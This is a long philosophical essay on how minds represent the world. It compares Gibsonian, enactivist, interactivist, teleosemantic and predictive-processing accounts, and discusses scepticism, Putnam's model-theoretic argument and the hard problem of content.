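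If so, we don't need a finished picture with every detail present at once. O'Regan, whom Gefter quotes, says that "There is no final image" and compares seeing to asking and answering questions about what is before us. When we want a detail, we move our eyes to it. Experiments on "change blindness" lend this some support. O'Regan and others showed people photographs in which something large changed just as a few spots flashed up elsewhere on the screen, and people often missed the change even though they were expecting one. They would hardly have missed it if they had been comparing two complete inner pictures, but perhaps they had the pictures and failed to compare them.

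The philosopher Andy Clark objects that the brain does a lot of visual processing that doesn't count as action. For example, separate pathways process what a thing is and where it is, and combining their results requires no bodily movement. He adds that perception filters out most of the detail of our movements and keeps what suits our purposes.

The "mastery" of the woman at the table also involves being ready for changes that may never happen, since she may not lower her head. This readiness can be wrong, for instance if the plate is a flat oval tilted so that it looks round. A readiness that can be correct or incorrect looks rather like a representation, although it represents what would follow from her movements and doesn't resemble a plate.

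### Was the world there first?

Varela, Thompson and Rosch contrasted their view with Gibson's, and the two seem far apart. Gibson wrote that an organism depends on its environment for its life, but the environment doesn't depend on the organism for its existence. He described an animal's niche as a set of affordances and thought that some niches might still be empty, because no animal had yet used their affordances. For an enactivist, a niche without an animal makes little sense, because the animal's way of life is part of what makes it a niche.

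Much of this disagreement depends on what "world" means. If it means everything that matters to a creature, such as food, danger and places to sit, then Gibson agrees that it involves the creature. The pond's surface is a floor only because there are water bugs. If it means rock, water and light, then enactivists have given no reason to think that these couldn't exist before living things, and their account of the cell assumes that matter and energy exist before the membrane does. Maturana and Varela described their position as a middle way between solipsism and the view that we represent a ready-made world, which suggests that they didn't mean to deny that anything existed before life.

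Gibson still differs from the enactivists in treating perception as finding what the environment offers. Enactivists emphasise that animals also change what it offers, as bees have changed flowers. On their view, the animal and its surroundings both have a history, and neither is a fixed standard for judging the other. Gibson noticed that people level, pave and build to alter what their surroundings afford them, but he insisted that the result was "the same old environment modified by man".

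Several authors have since tried to combine the two. *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances* (Sepúlveda–Pedro, 2021) reviews a book in which the philosopher Manuel Heras-Escribano uses the ideas of pragmatist philosophers to give Gibson's a firmer basis. Others now describe affordances as processes in which the animal takes up something from the material world and thereby carries that world forward in a particular direction. This differs somewhat from Gibson's view that an affordance is always there to be perceived.

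### The postbox that isn't there

A walker, a snail and a bacterium all deal with things in front of them, but the carrier plans tomorrow's journey in her kitchen, where no light from Corley reaches her. She can also think about a town that was never built, or about whether her prices are fair. Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio called problems like these "representation-hungry" in 1994. When the thing in question is absent or has no particular look, it is hard to see what could guide the thinker except something inside her that stands for it.

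Fodor and Pylyshyn end their paper with a version of this objection. If you see the Pole Star, you see an enormous ball of hot gas, whether or not you know it. But if you see it *as* the Pole Star, it doesn't follow that you see it as a ball of gas, because that depends on what you know. They argue that believing, expecting and thinking about things all work like "seeing as". The usual explanation is that a thinker can represent one thing in several ways. Gibson began with perception and, they think, underestimated how much he would have to replace.

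Gibson did discuss absent things, and William Mace, one of Turvey's three co-authors, has reviewed the extensions into cognition that Gibson suggested. Gibson held that people apprehend the postbox as part of their neighbourhood whether or not they can see it, and that everyone over the age of six knows where the nearest one is. This has some appeal for a postbox round the corner, because the walker saw it disappear behind the edge of a building and can bring it back into view by retracing her steps, so she perceived that it was hidden. But if workmen took it away last night without her knowledge, she will still think there is a postbox round the corner and set off with her letter. Nothing in the light or the street will then correspond to what she thinks, so the content of her thought must come from somewhere else.

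Noë gives a similar reply in his later work. He suggests that hidden and distant things can be present to us because we have access to them. We feel that the back of a tomato is there because we could turn it round, and a friend in another city is present in a weaker way because we could visit. This does not cover people in the past, such as the princes in the Tower, or abstract objects, such as the number twelve.

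For abstract things, the most developed reply appeals to other people. Ramstead and colleagues distinguish natural affordances, which depend on reliable correlations, from conventional ones, which depend on shared expectations. An unpaved road affords a trek to anyone who can walk, while a red light affords stopping only to people who share a rule about red lights. Ramstead and colleagues propose that children come to have thoughts with content, which can be right or wrong about something, by growing up among people who attend to certain things, respond to them in certain ways and correct those who don't. A child could learn about the number twelve in the same way, by joining in as others count, share things out and complain when someone gets too few.

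But Ramstead and colleagues keep representations, and reject the stricter enactivist position that the study of the mind should do without them. In their view, basic mental processes have no content, and people acquire content by taking part in social practices. They also borrow from theories in which the brain continually predicts its input. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin likewise accept that creatures with language have content but deny that basic perception does, because they doubt that anyone can explain how content could arise there. So in their leading reply on abstract thought, enactivists accept part of the objection, and insist only that representation develops late and through the community.

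Absent things still need explaining, and they matter to animals that have no conventions. A resting rat can't see the maze, yet its place cells can fire in the order of a route through it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take the rat to be comparing routes. An enactivist can say that the cells are preparing the body to run, and so are part of a loop of sensing and moving that the rat hasn't yet completed. That may well be right, but it doesn't rule out that the rat is comparing routes. If the firing order fits the maze, and the rat would go wrong if it didn't, then the preparation has the feature that led people to talk about maps.

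## Representations built for action

If cells in a resting rat's brain prepare the animal to run a route, and that preparation can fit the maze or fail to fit it, then the case gives some support to both the picture view and the interactive view of knowledge. Several philosophers have built theories of representation on states like this. They agree with picture theorists that something inside the animal represents the world, but hold that it does so because of its role in the animal's actions.

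### Two flies, a worm and a hawk

The book that Mark Bickhard wrote with Richie belongs to a larger theory, interactivism, which he has been developing since the early 1970s. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard starts from the problem of what to do next, which every acting creature faces. For a bacterium the problem is simple, because what it detects directly triggers what it does. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and tumbles for a moment when the sugar thins out. But a frog may have two flies and a worm within reach of its tongue while the shadow of a hawk overhead gives it a reason to jump into the pond. It can't do everything at once, so it needs some way of keeping track of what it could do before it acts. Bickhard thinks representation begins with these inner indications of possible interactions.

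Such an indication can be true or false. A frog that is ready to flick its tongue to the left and eat is treating its situation as one in which this will work. That is true only if there is something edible on the left, no glass in the way, and so on without end. The frog takes these conditions for granted without representing them one by one, and Bickhard counts them as the indication's content.

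If the frog flicks its tongue and gets nothing, the indication was false, and the frog can detect this because what it was ready for hasn't happened. Bickhard calls this system-detectable error and thinks every theory of representation must allow for it, since animals correct themselves and learn from mistakes. He argues that the picture account can't, because the frog could check an inner picture of a fly only against more pictures, as in the sceptical argument that von Glasersfeld thought irrefutable. Bickhard's account avoids this problem because the frog compares what it was ready for with what then happened to it, and it has access to both.

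The frog's eye still has to respond to flies, or its indications would be useless. But Bickhard distinguishes this contact with the world from content, or what a state represents. Some state of the eye and brain occurs mostly when there is a fly to the left, and it readies the frog to flick its tongue left. The state needn't represent a fly, just as the bacterium needn't represent sugar. If the state did represent whatever causes it, Bickhard asks, which cause would it represent? When someone sees a table, the causes of her brain activity include the light, the table a minute ago, the tree it came from and the sun that fed the tree.

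Indications can also depend on one another. A person can get a drink from the fridge only after opening the door. Bickhard, borrowing from Piaget, describes a child's toy block as a cluster of such possibilities. The child can look at one face, turn the block and look at another, drop it or chew it, and each possibility leads to the others. The cluster survives when she puts the block in the toy box, because she can open the box again, but not when someone burns the block.

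This gives interactivism an answer to the case of the missing postbox, which was awkward for Gibson. Someone who believes there is a postbox round the corner is ready to walk there and post a letter, and that readiness is false if workmen have taken the box away. Abstract things are harder to explain. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard 2009) describes a system that tries any action three times before giving up, and a second system that monitors the first as the first monitors the world. The second could come to pick out what all such runs of three have in common. This shows how a creature might begin to represent the number three, but it is far from an account of arithmetic.

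Bickhard shares the enactivists' belief that mind grows out of the way living things keep themselves going, but in *Inter- and En- activism* (2016) he disagrees with them about inner representation. Many enactivists reject it because encodings fail to explain it. Bickhard thinks this is a bad inference, since encodings needn't be the only kind of representation. He also complains that enactivists describe organisms from outside. When a biologist says that a bacterium is "making sense" of its surroundings, this may be true only from the biologist's point of view.

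His own explanation starts with a candle flame, which melts the wax and draws in the oxygen it needs but can do nothing else when the wax runs out. A bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling, depending on which will keep it alive. Whatever helps such a system last serves a function for it, whether or not anyone is watching. Di Paolo's account of the cell that must open and close at the right times seems fairly close to this. The two disagree more clearly about whether the creature has inner states that are true or false.

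### What is the frog's eye for?

Bickhard explains content by what keeps a creature going now, whereas supporters of teleosemantics hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and they usually derive that function from a history of selection. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that can't pump is still a heart, but a failing one. A belief or percept can likewise fail at its function, and the theory uses this to explain how representations can be false.

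The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by the job of whatever uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, who run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These are good responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and on this theory they settle what each call means. A call that sends the troop into the trees when there is no leopard is therefore false, even if the caller gave it sincerely.

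The same idea explains some things about maps that likeness alone cannot. As Goodman pointed out, if a map resembles a town, the town also resembles the map. But the surveyor keeps changing the map until it fits the town, and doesn't move the streets to fit the map. The direction of this adjustment makes the map a map *of* the town. A wine stain shaped like the town isn't a map, because no one adjusted it to fit anything. A misprinted map is still about the town, since the surveyor was trying to match that town.

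For animals, it is harder to say what the adjustment was for. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving, and will fill themselves with lead pellets rolled past them. Millikan says a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she takes the frog's inner state to mean "frog food there". But one could also say that the state means "small, dark, moving thing there", in which case the frog is right about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food. Small, dark, moving things were usually food in the ponds where frogs evolved, so a frog that detected one usually detected the other, and the history of selection seems to fit both answers.

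The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar case from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards magnetic north, into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upwards and kill them. The magnets may then have misrepresented where the safe mud is. Or their function may be to indicate local magnetic north, in which case they have worked correctly.

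If we choose the useful property every time, we get odd results. There is no clear reason to stop at "food", since an infected fly or a crow standing behind the frog would also have spoiled the meal. Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation gives some an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. By Millikan's test, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk up to a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. Millikan accepts the result, and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since no animal can see that something is nutritious.

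Karen Neander and Peter Schulte argue that Millikan's answer fits badly with the science of vision, in which the brain works out a thing's visible features before its hidden ones. Researchers explaining why the frog snapped will find "small, dark and moving" more useful, while those explaining why frogs have such eyes at all will need to mention food. Choosing the content to suit the explanation may be the best anyone can do for the frog, but it makes the content depend partly on what the researcher is trying to explain.

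Bickhard's objection to teleosemantics is more general. He borrows Millikan's example of a lion that comes into existence by chance, molecule for molecule the same as a lion in the zoo. The new lion has no ancestors, so on her theory its heart has no function and its brain represents nothing, though it will stalk a zebra just as the other would. Bickhard concludes that function, in Millikan's sense, makes no difference to what an animal does. A frog also cannot consult its evolutionary history to find out what its states mean, so he thinks that on Millikan's account it could never discover that one of them was false.

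But the pellet is awkward for Bickhard too. A frog that snaps at a pellet and swallows it may have done everything it was ready to do, with no sign that anything went wrong. Bickhard can still say the indication was false, because eating the pellet doesn't help keep the frog alive. But then the falsehood depends on facts about frogs and lead, much as it does for Millikan, and the frog can detect only some of its errors.

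### Lists, hens and a robot

Elizabeth Anscombe observed that the same list of groceries can tell a shopper what to buy or record what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is a record. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations describe the world and direct action at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books.

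Her simplest example is the call a hen gives when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It helps them only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the place as having food. Millikan assumes that the call makes a chick run directly, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food there, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should go. Where the hen finds food determines where the chicks run. The dance of the honey bee works similarly, since the place it shows is both where the nectar is and where to fly.

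Millikan thinks such states are more basic than beliefs and desires, which are useless until a creature can combine them. My belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard is no use to me until I want to stay dry. She also suggests that Gibson's affordances are states of this kind, though Gibson avoided talk of inner representations. A person who sees a gap in a hedge as something to go through has a perception that both describes the hedge and guides her through it.

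The idea is hard to keep within these bounds. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that combining it with the central claims of teleosemantics implies that every representation must both describe and direct, which would remove one of the main reasons for introducing the idea. Another risk is counting anything that makes a system move as a representation, even the bending strip in a thermostat. Ward (2026) proposes that directing states count as representations when they help to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome despite varying conditions inside or outside it.

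Andy Clark's book *Being There* (1997) popularized a similar idea in cognitive science under the name "action-oriented representation". One of his examples is a robot, built by Maja Matarić at MIT, that wandered along the walls of an office. It stored each landmark as a combination of its own movement and its sensor readings, such as a wall on its right while it headed south. To send the robot to a landmark, a user activated its stored representation, and the activation spread through neighbouring landmarks until it reached the robot's present position. The robot then set off in the direction the activation had come from. No separate part of the robot had to read the map and work out what to do.

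The visitor with the memorised street map has to find herself on it and turn it to match the way she is facing before she can use it. The robot never has to do this, because its map consists of its own movements and sensations. But such a map is of little use to anybody else. The doctor could use the carrier's paper strip to work out where on the road to put a clinic, but she could not easily do so from a record of how the carrier's van had felt to drive.

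### Shea's two relations

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea tries to explain when such inner states represent something, and what they represent, without assuming that they all do so in the same way. He starts with what a system achieves. A rat, for example, reliably gets to food from different starting points and despite obstacles, and it does so because getting food in the past kept it alive, taught it something or helped its ancestors to breed. Shea calls such outcomes the system's task functions. He then asks which relations between the system's inner states and the world explain its success.

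Sometimes the relation is simple correlation. The cricket's nerve cell fires fast when a bat is near, and that correlation is all the cricket needs to escape. Sometimes the relation is shared structure, which bears on content only when the system uses it to succeed. If a rat chooses the shorter of two routes by running through the sequences of place cells for both, the links between the cells affect its choice. The match between those links and the maze's layout then helps explain why the rat arrives sooner.

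For Shea, some representations are pictures and some are not, and an animal's brain may contain both. He also partly answers the example of the accidental lion. Its states would have no content at first, but they would soon acquire some, because learning and survival, like ancestry, can give them functions. Two identical lions would still differ briefly in what they represent, which Bickhard would find unacceptable. This will bother someone less if they accept that history can matter to what a thing is, as it does to whether a signature is genuine.

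### The brain that guesses ahead

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and uses the errors to revise its predictions. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of this kind for vision in 1999. Each level of their network predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the difference between prediction and activity. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of the network's error-signalling units behaved like cells in the visual cortex that respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so a long line is easy to predict and produces little error.

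How far an error changes the estimate depends on how reliable the signal is. Suppose the resident is walking home and expects the steps to be 20 metres ahead, give or take 4 metres, while his eyes tell him that they are 10 metres ahead. In many versions of the theory, the brain corrects its estimate by the error multiplied by a weight:

new estimate = expectation + *k* × (signal − expectation), where *k* = σₑ² ÷ (σₑ² + σₛ²).

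Here σₑ is the uncertainty of the expectation and σₛ that of the signal. On a clear day, his eyes might be accurate to within 2 metres, so *k* is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, and he expects the steps at 12 metres. In fog, they may be accurate only to within 8 metres, so *k* is 0.2 and he expects the steps at 18 metres, relying mostly on what he already believed.

An animal can also remove a prediction error by acting. According to Karl Friston's version of the theory, when someone reaches for a cup, her brain predicts the sensations she would have if her arm were already stretched out. Her actual sensations differ, and her reflexes move the arm until they match. Action changes the world to fit the prediction, whereas perception revises the prediction. Anscombe's two lists differ in the same way.

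Picture theorists claim this theory as support for their view because it needs a model. The resident's brain can predict what he will see next only if something in it reflects how steps, distances and fog produce what reaches his eyes. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that the brain infers hidden causes from the evidence of the senses and is shut off from the world behind that evidence. This is close to the view that Gibson rejected. Gładziejewski has argued that these models are structural representations, which work like maps.

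Interactive theorists can point out that the model is compared only with the next signal, never with the world, and that the organism causes many of those signals by moving. Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), takes the model to be no richer than the next action requires. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld go further, and think the brain keeps the animal in tune with its affordances rather than testing hypotheses like a scientist. All of them can accept the equation above, because it describes how an estimate changes but not whether the estimate is a description of the steps or a readiness to step down.

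Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, applies these ideas to human thinking. Suppose a woman's boss gives her a new task at the same desk. What she learned to do before may now be wrong, but if she overwrote it, she would have to relearn it when the old task came back. Pesonen draws on research suggesting that people instead store separate models of different situations and use one at a time to make predictions. If it fails repeatedly, they switch to another, mix parts of several or learn a new one. Pesonen holds that we should judge such models by whether they suit their purpose, and should stop treating truth or reference as what makes them representations.

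### Pictures after all, or no pictures at all?

Enactivists may object that this is the picture account again. Hutto and Myin allow that the frog's eye and the rat's brain respond to things in ways that selection favoured, but deny that this gives them content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the objection combines two separate requirements. Content must be able to be true or false, and it must present a thing in one way and not another, as when someone thinks of a star as the Pole Star but not as a ball of gas. The objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both. The frog's perception plainly has trouble meeting the second, since nobody can settle whether the frog sees food or a small, dark, moving thing. It comes closer to meeting the first, because the frog could be wrong on either reading.

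Bickhard insists that his indications are not pictures. He discusses Robert Cummins's example of a toy car that takes a card with a groove in it. A peg follows the groove and turns the wheels, so a card whose groove has the shape of a maze will steer the car through the maze. Bickhard points out that if the car instead responded to patterns of magnetism along the groove, the same card would have quite a different structure for the car. And if the aim were to make the car hit a wall, a card that fitted the maze would be the wrong one. The likeness between card and maze therefore matters only in light of how the car responds to the card and what the car is meant to do.

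Picture theorists gave up that claim when they appealed to use. Once the car reads grooves and has to get through the maze, some cards fit and others don't. The same seems true of Bickhard's web of indications. If the child is ready to open the toy box and then pick up the block, one possibility in her web leads to another, and her readiness is correct only if opening the box does lead to the block. That is a match between relations, even if the things related are her own possible actions. I think Bickhard can reply that the match results from her being right and isn't what makes the web a representation, but that reply no longer keeps likeness out of the explanation of her success.

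Defenders of the mimetic view object that these theories give up likeness. For the hen's call they do, but it is hard to see what is lost, since a single call that means "food here" has hardly any structure to share with anything. The objection matters more for Pesonen, who argues that almost anything can represent anything. If someone at dinner uses a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities lie, the pepper mill represents Kaunas for the moment. But Pesonen adds that studying the pepper mill will not teach anyone anything new about Kaunas, and that it would be surprising if a model supported interesting, correct inferences without capturing some important aspect of its target. The diners can learn from the arrangement which city lies between the other two, as long as the objects are in the right order.

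## How a knower can be wrong and find out

If one of the diners doubts that the pepper mill is in the right place, she can check a map of Lithuania. The map may be wrong too, but she could go to Lithuania and see for herself. On the picture account, however, seeing a place only gives her another picture of it, so it seems she can never compare her pictures with the country itself.

Piaget described the copy theory of knowledge as circular, because to copy something we must already know it, but according to the theory we can know it only by copying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* suggests that perhaps no objection has done more to turn philosophers against the idea that truth is agreement with the facts. Von Glasersfeld retells an example from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. An apple seems to us smooth, scented, sweet and yellow, but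 it may lack these properties and have others that our senses miss. Von Glasersfeld adds that Kant made the problem worse, because if space and time belong to our way of experiencing, we can't even be sure that the apple is a separate thing.

### The copying argument

Set out in full, the argument has six steps.

1. To know a thing is to have an accurate copy of it.
2. Nobody knows a thing without also knowing that the copy is accurate.
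3. The only way to find out whether a copy is accurate is to compare it with the original.
4. To make the comparison, one has to know the original in some way other than by copying it.
5. There is no other way, because all knowing is copying.
6. So nobody knows anything. Since we do know things, knowing can't be copying.

The second step is doubtful. On the usual definitions, someone knows that the cat is in the garden if it is there and she has good reason to think so. She needn't know that her belief is true, and a small child may never have considered the question. The encyclopedia suggests that the argument confuses knowing something with knowing that one knows it. Xenophanes, whom von Glasersfeld quotes as an early sceptic, accepted that a man might say what is completely true without being aware of it. So knowledge might still resemble the world even if nobody could ever confirm that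 it does.

But someone who wants a reason to trust her beliefs still needs a way to check them. The third step allows only direct comparison. The encyclopedia's answer is an analogy. Water is H₂O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew chemistry, and we can still find out whether a glass contains water by tasting it. In the same way, truth may consist in agreement with the facts even though we test for it by other means. Plato's own manuscript of the *Theaetetus* is lost, but editors still find mistakes in the surviving copies, because a sentence breaks off or one copy has a line that another lacks.

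A sceptic will reply that people learned to trust the taste of water because they could also recognise water in other ways, whereas we have never had another way to recognise reality. This is a fair objection, but it is a problem for every theory of knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, finding out whether a belief fits with all of one's other beliefs is no easier than finding out whether it fits the facts. Viability is no easier to check. To tell that an idea has served her purpose, a person has to remember what she wanted and recognise what she got, and she can be mistaken about both.

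Gibson would reject the fifth step, since he thought we see the apple and not a copy of it. Interactivists reject the first step. In *Interactivist Refutation of Radical Epistemic Skepticism*, Mirski and Teske (2023) trace the sceptic's problem to a mistaken view of how minds work. They think the problem disappears once we adopt Bickhard's view, in which a creature detects its errors when what it was ready for doesn't happen. Picture theorists can use the same check, however. If the carrier's strip shows Corley 5 km past Barton, she expects houses there, and when she sees only fields she knows something is wrong.

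She doesn't yet know what is wrong. The mark on the strip may be in the wrong place, the van's distance counter may be faulty, or she may have taken a wrong turning. A failed prediction casts doubt on everything she used to make it. To find out which part is wrong, she needs a second way of measuring the distance that doesn't rely on the same things.

### Two surveyors

Suppose two surveyors measure the length of a room. One lays a steel tape along the floor and reads 8.00 metres. The other uses a device that times a pulse of light from one wall to the opposite wall and back. The pulse takes 53.4 billionths of a second, and light travels about 30 cm in each billionth, so the device also shows 8.00 metres. Neither surveyor has compared her figure with the room as it is apart from anyone's experience of it. But if each instrument could show any length up to 20 metres, to the nearest centimetre,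 and the readings had nothing to do with the room or with each other, they would agree to within a centimetre only about three times in 2,000.

So something probably makes them agree, though it need not be the length of the room. Suppose the tape has stretched, so that each metre marked on it is really 1.05 metres long, and the room is really 8.40 metres long. The first surveyor still reads 8.00. The second now uses a different method, borrowing the tape to mark off 2 metres along the end wall from one corner. From the far end of this line, she measures the angle between the line and the far corner of the adjoining side wall. The angle is 76 degrees, so she calculates that the room is four times as long as her line, or 8 metres. The two agree again, and both are wrong by 40 cm, because both relied on the tape. Similarly, when two manuscripts of Plato share an odd mistake, editors conclude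 that both scribes copied the same faulty source, so they don't treat the shared reading as two independent pieces of evidence for what he wrote.

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only to the extent that they could have gone wrong independently. A steel tape and a timed light pulse have little in common, so it is hard to think of an accident that would lengthen the tape and shorten the pulse's travel time by just the amounts needed to keep the distance readings equal.

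A constructivist will say that the surveyors have still only compared experience with experience, since one saw a mark on a tape and the other saw figures on a screen. People also built these instruments to agree, and a manufacturer whose device disagreed with good tapes would adjust it. On this view, it is no surprise that our constructions fit together, because we have worked hard to make them fit.

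A manufacturer can adjust a measuring device until it agrees with a tape over 5 metres, but that doesn't guarantee that the two will agree over 8 metres, or in a room built after the device left the factory. If they keep agreeing in new rooms, the adjustment can't be the whole reason, but the length of the rooms would explain the agreement. A constructivist can decline to explain it, but then has to treat every new agreement as one more fact about experience.

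The constructivist is right that the surveyors can't rule out every alternative. If they were brains in a vat, the computer feeding them their experiences could make the tape and light readings agree. Even then, something in the computer would have to store a quantity that both readings depended on. The agreement would still be evidence of a common source, though the surveyors would be badly wrong about what that source was like. The copying argument shows that no check of this kind gives certainty, but it doesn't show that the checks are worthless or that the room isn't 8 metres long.

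The philosopher Brand Blanshard thought that a picture theorist couldn't be content with this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes his argument, if truth consists in correspondence to the facts, then beliefs that cohere with one another might still fail to match the facts, so coherence wouldn't be a test of truth. He concluded that truth must itself be coherence. This would follow if a test had to be infallible. The stretched tape shows that the surveyors' test is fallible. Russell's library catalogue is fallible too, and people still use catalogues to find out which books are on the shelves.

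### Cats and cherries

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, asked how anyone's words or thoughts come to be about one thing and not another. He was attacking the view he called metaphysical realism, which holds that the world is so independent of us that a theory could pass every test we might ever devise and still be false.

Suppose we had such an ideal theory, which was consistent, predicted every observation correctly and was as simple and elegant as we liked. Suppose also that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory implies this. Logicians have proved that, for every infinite size, some collection of objects of that size makes everything in such a theory true, though the objects may only be numbers. We can choose a collection the same size as the world and pair its members one to one with the things in the world. We then count whatever relations hold among the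 members as holding among the things paired with them. This matches the theory's words to the world in a way that makes the whole theory true. Putnam asks in what sense the theory could then be false.

Newman had argued in much the same way against Russell, and the obvious answer is that this isn't the matching we had in mind. "Cat" refers to cats, not to whatever we have paired with some set of numbers. Putnam replies that the strange matching fits everything anyone will ever observe, so it is hard to say what makes it the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a later example of his, the sentence "A cat is on a mat". One can reinterpret its words as follows:

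- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as is actually the case, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, the tiny constituents of protons, which no cherry can be on.

On this reading, the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Someone who knew only when people would accept the sentence couldn't tell whether it was about cats or cherries.

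Most people would say that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause us to use the word. Putnam answers that "causes" is also a word, and it is just as puzzling what it refers to. David Lewis and other realists replied that this misses the point, because the causing itself links the word to cats, whether or not we can describe it. This seems right. The carrier's strip is about the road because she drives along it, and she doesn't need a theory of driving to do that. But a realist who accepts this has to admit that he can't establish what his words refer to just by thinking about them.

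Putnam still held, in what he called internal realism, that speakers "mirror the world" by building a symbolic representation of their environment, and he thought this helped to explain why using language gets people what they want. He gave up only the attempt to describe the relation between representation and the world from outside every theory. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he held that the sceptic and the metaphysical realist both imagine a standpoint outside any language or scheme of description, and that no such standpoint exists. He later reconsidered internal realism too.

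If no ideal theory can be false, then investigation could in principle expose every error. Putnam acknowledged that this view is close to Peirce's. Both views have difficulty with buried secrets, facts that investigation can no longer recover, such as whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock.

### Mistaken or unlucky?

Interactive theorists have to say what makes a response mistaken, even though they don't have to explain how a knower checks a copy against the world. A response can fail without being mistaken. Suppose the carrier drives to Corley to charge her van and finds that there has never been a charger there. She was mistaken. If there is a charger, but lightning cut off the power ten minutes before she arrived, she was only unlucky. She can also be mistaken and lucky, if there is no charger but a farmer lets her plug the van in at his barn. If we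 look only at whether her trip succeeded, we will treat the first two cases as the same and wrongly conclude that she was right in the third.

In the carrier's case we can tell a mistake from bad luck by asking what she believed. We can't ask a frog, but it too can be mistaken, when it snaps at a lead pellet, or unlucky, when a gust of wind carries off a real fly. Bickhard's account has trouble separating the two, because the frog's readiness to snap presupposes everything that must hold for snapping to get it a meal, and that includes still air as much as a fly. So the gust makes the readiness false, just as the pellet does. Teleosemantics does a little better, because it can pick out the conditions that explain why snapping succeeded in the past. Flies fed the frog's ancestors, while still air merely didn't interfere. But that is a difference of degree, and it gives no clear answer when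 the fly is just out of reach, for example.

Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, mentions Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's work that collected empty soda cans from offices, as proof that complex behaviour doesn't require an inner representation of the world. If Herbert picks up a full can, the people in the office will call it a mistake because they know what Herbert is for. But if nothing in Herbert represents the can as empty, then nothing in it is false, and it has only failed to meet their standard.

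### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) argue that simple minds are like this, except that natural selection, not an engineer, has shaped what they respond to. They call a mind, or part of a mind, basic if it doesn't depend on language and culture. Their argument starts from the idea that, in nature, one thing carries information about another when the two vary together reliably enough, as the number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age. This kind of information is common and scientists can measure it. But the rings aren't a claim that the tree is eighty years old. If a tree fails to grow a ring in a severe drought, someone who counts its rings will get its age wrong, but the tree hasn't made a mistake.

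Content must be able to be true or false, and a brain state doesn't become true or false just by varying with something in the world. So a scientist who wants to explain how simple creatures perceive can't assume that their brain states have content, because that is what needs explaining. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content. They think that science offers no information to build on except this kind of covariation, so they conclude that basic minds have no content. On their view, only people who have grown up in a culture, with its shared practices, have thoughts that can be true or false.

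Supporters of teleosemantics reply that they never relied only on a state varying with something in the world, because they add that the state has the *function* of indicating something. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin answer that if such variation carries no content, the world has no ready-made meanings for an animal's brain to pick up and use. If the content comes instead from how the animal uses the state, biology can't settle whether the frog's state means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

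Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, argues that others solved the problem decades earlier. He agrees that content can't consist in two things varying together, because that relation, like resemblance, runs in both directions. He adds that content can't be an ordinary relation to an object, since such a relation requires both things to exist and people can think of things that don't. A function is different because a thing can fail to perform it. If the function of certain cells in the eye and brain is to indicate what is in front of a person, they perform it badly during a hallucination, and what they indicate is false.

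This explains how a state can be false if we already know its job. It doesn't settle whether the job of the frog's state is to indicate food or small, dark things, but a frog that snaps at a speck of light on the water is wrong either way.

Miłkowski's other objection is that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard. Nobody has a complete scientific theory of truth for ordinary languages either. Alfred Tarski, who defined truth for the artificial languages of logic, insisted that his definition didn't work for natural ones. If the lack of a theory is a reason to deny content to frogs, it is also a reason to deny it to people. But anyone who concludes that nothing people say is true or false can't consistently claim that this conclusion is true. Hutto and Myin could reply that speakers correct one another, which gives them a standard that frogs lack. Yet a whole town can wrongly believe that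 a bridge is safe. The townspeople's practices may explain why their words are about the bridge, but the cracks in it make their belief false. Since what a belief is about is separate from what makes it false, it is hard to see why practices could determine the first but biological functions couldn't.

### A belief that nobody acts on

A woman believes that the house behind hers has a blue back door, but the door is green. She has no reason to go and look, she never mentions the door to anyone, and the belief never affects anything she does before she dies. Her belief was false, but nobody found out and it did no harm.

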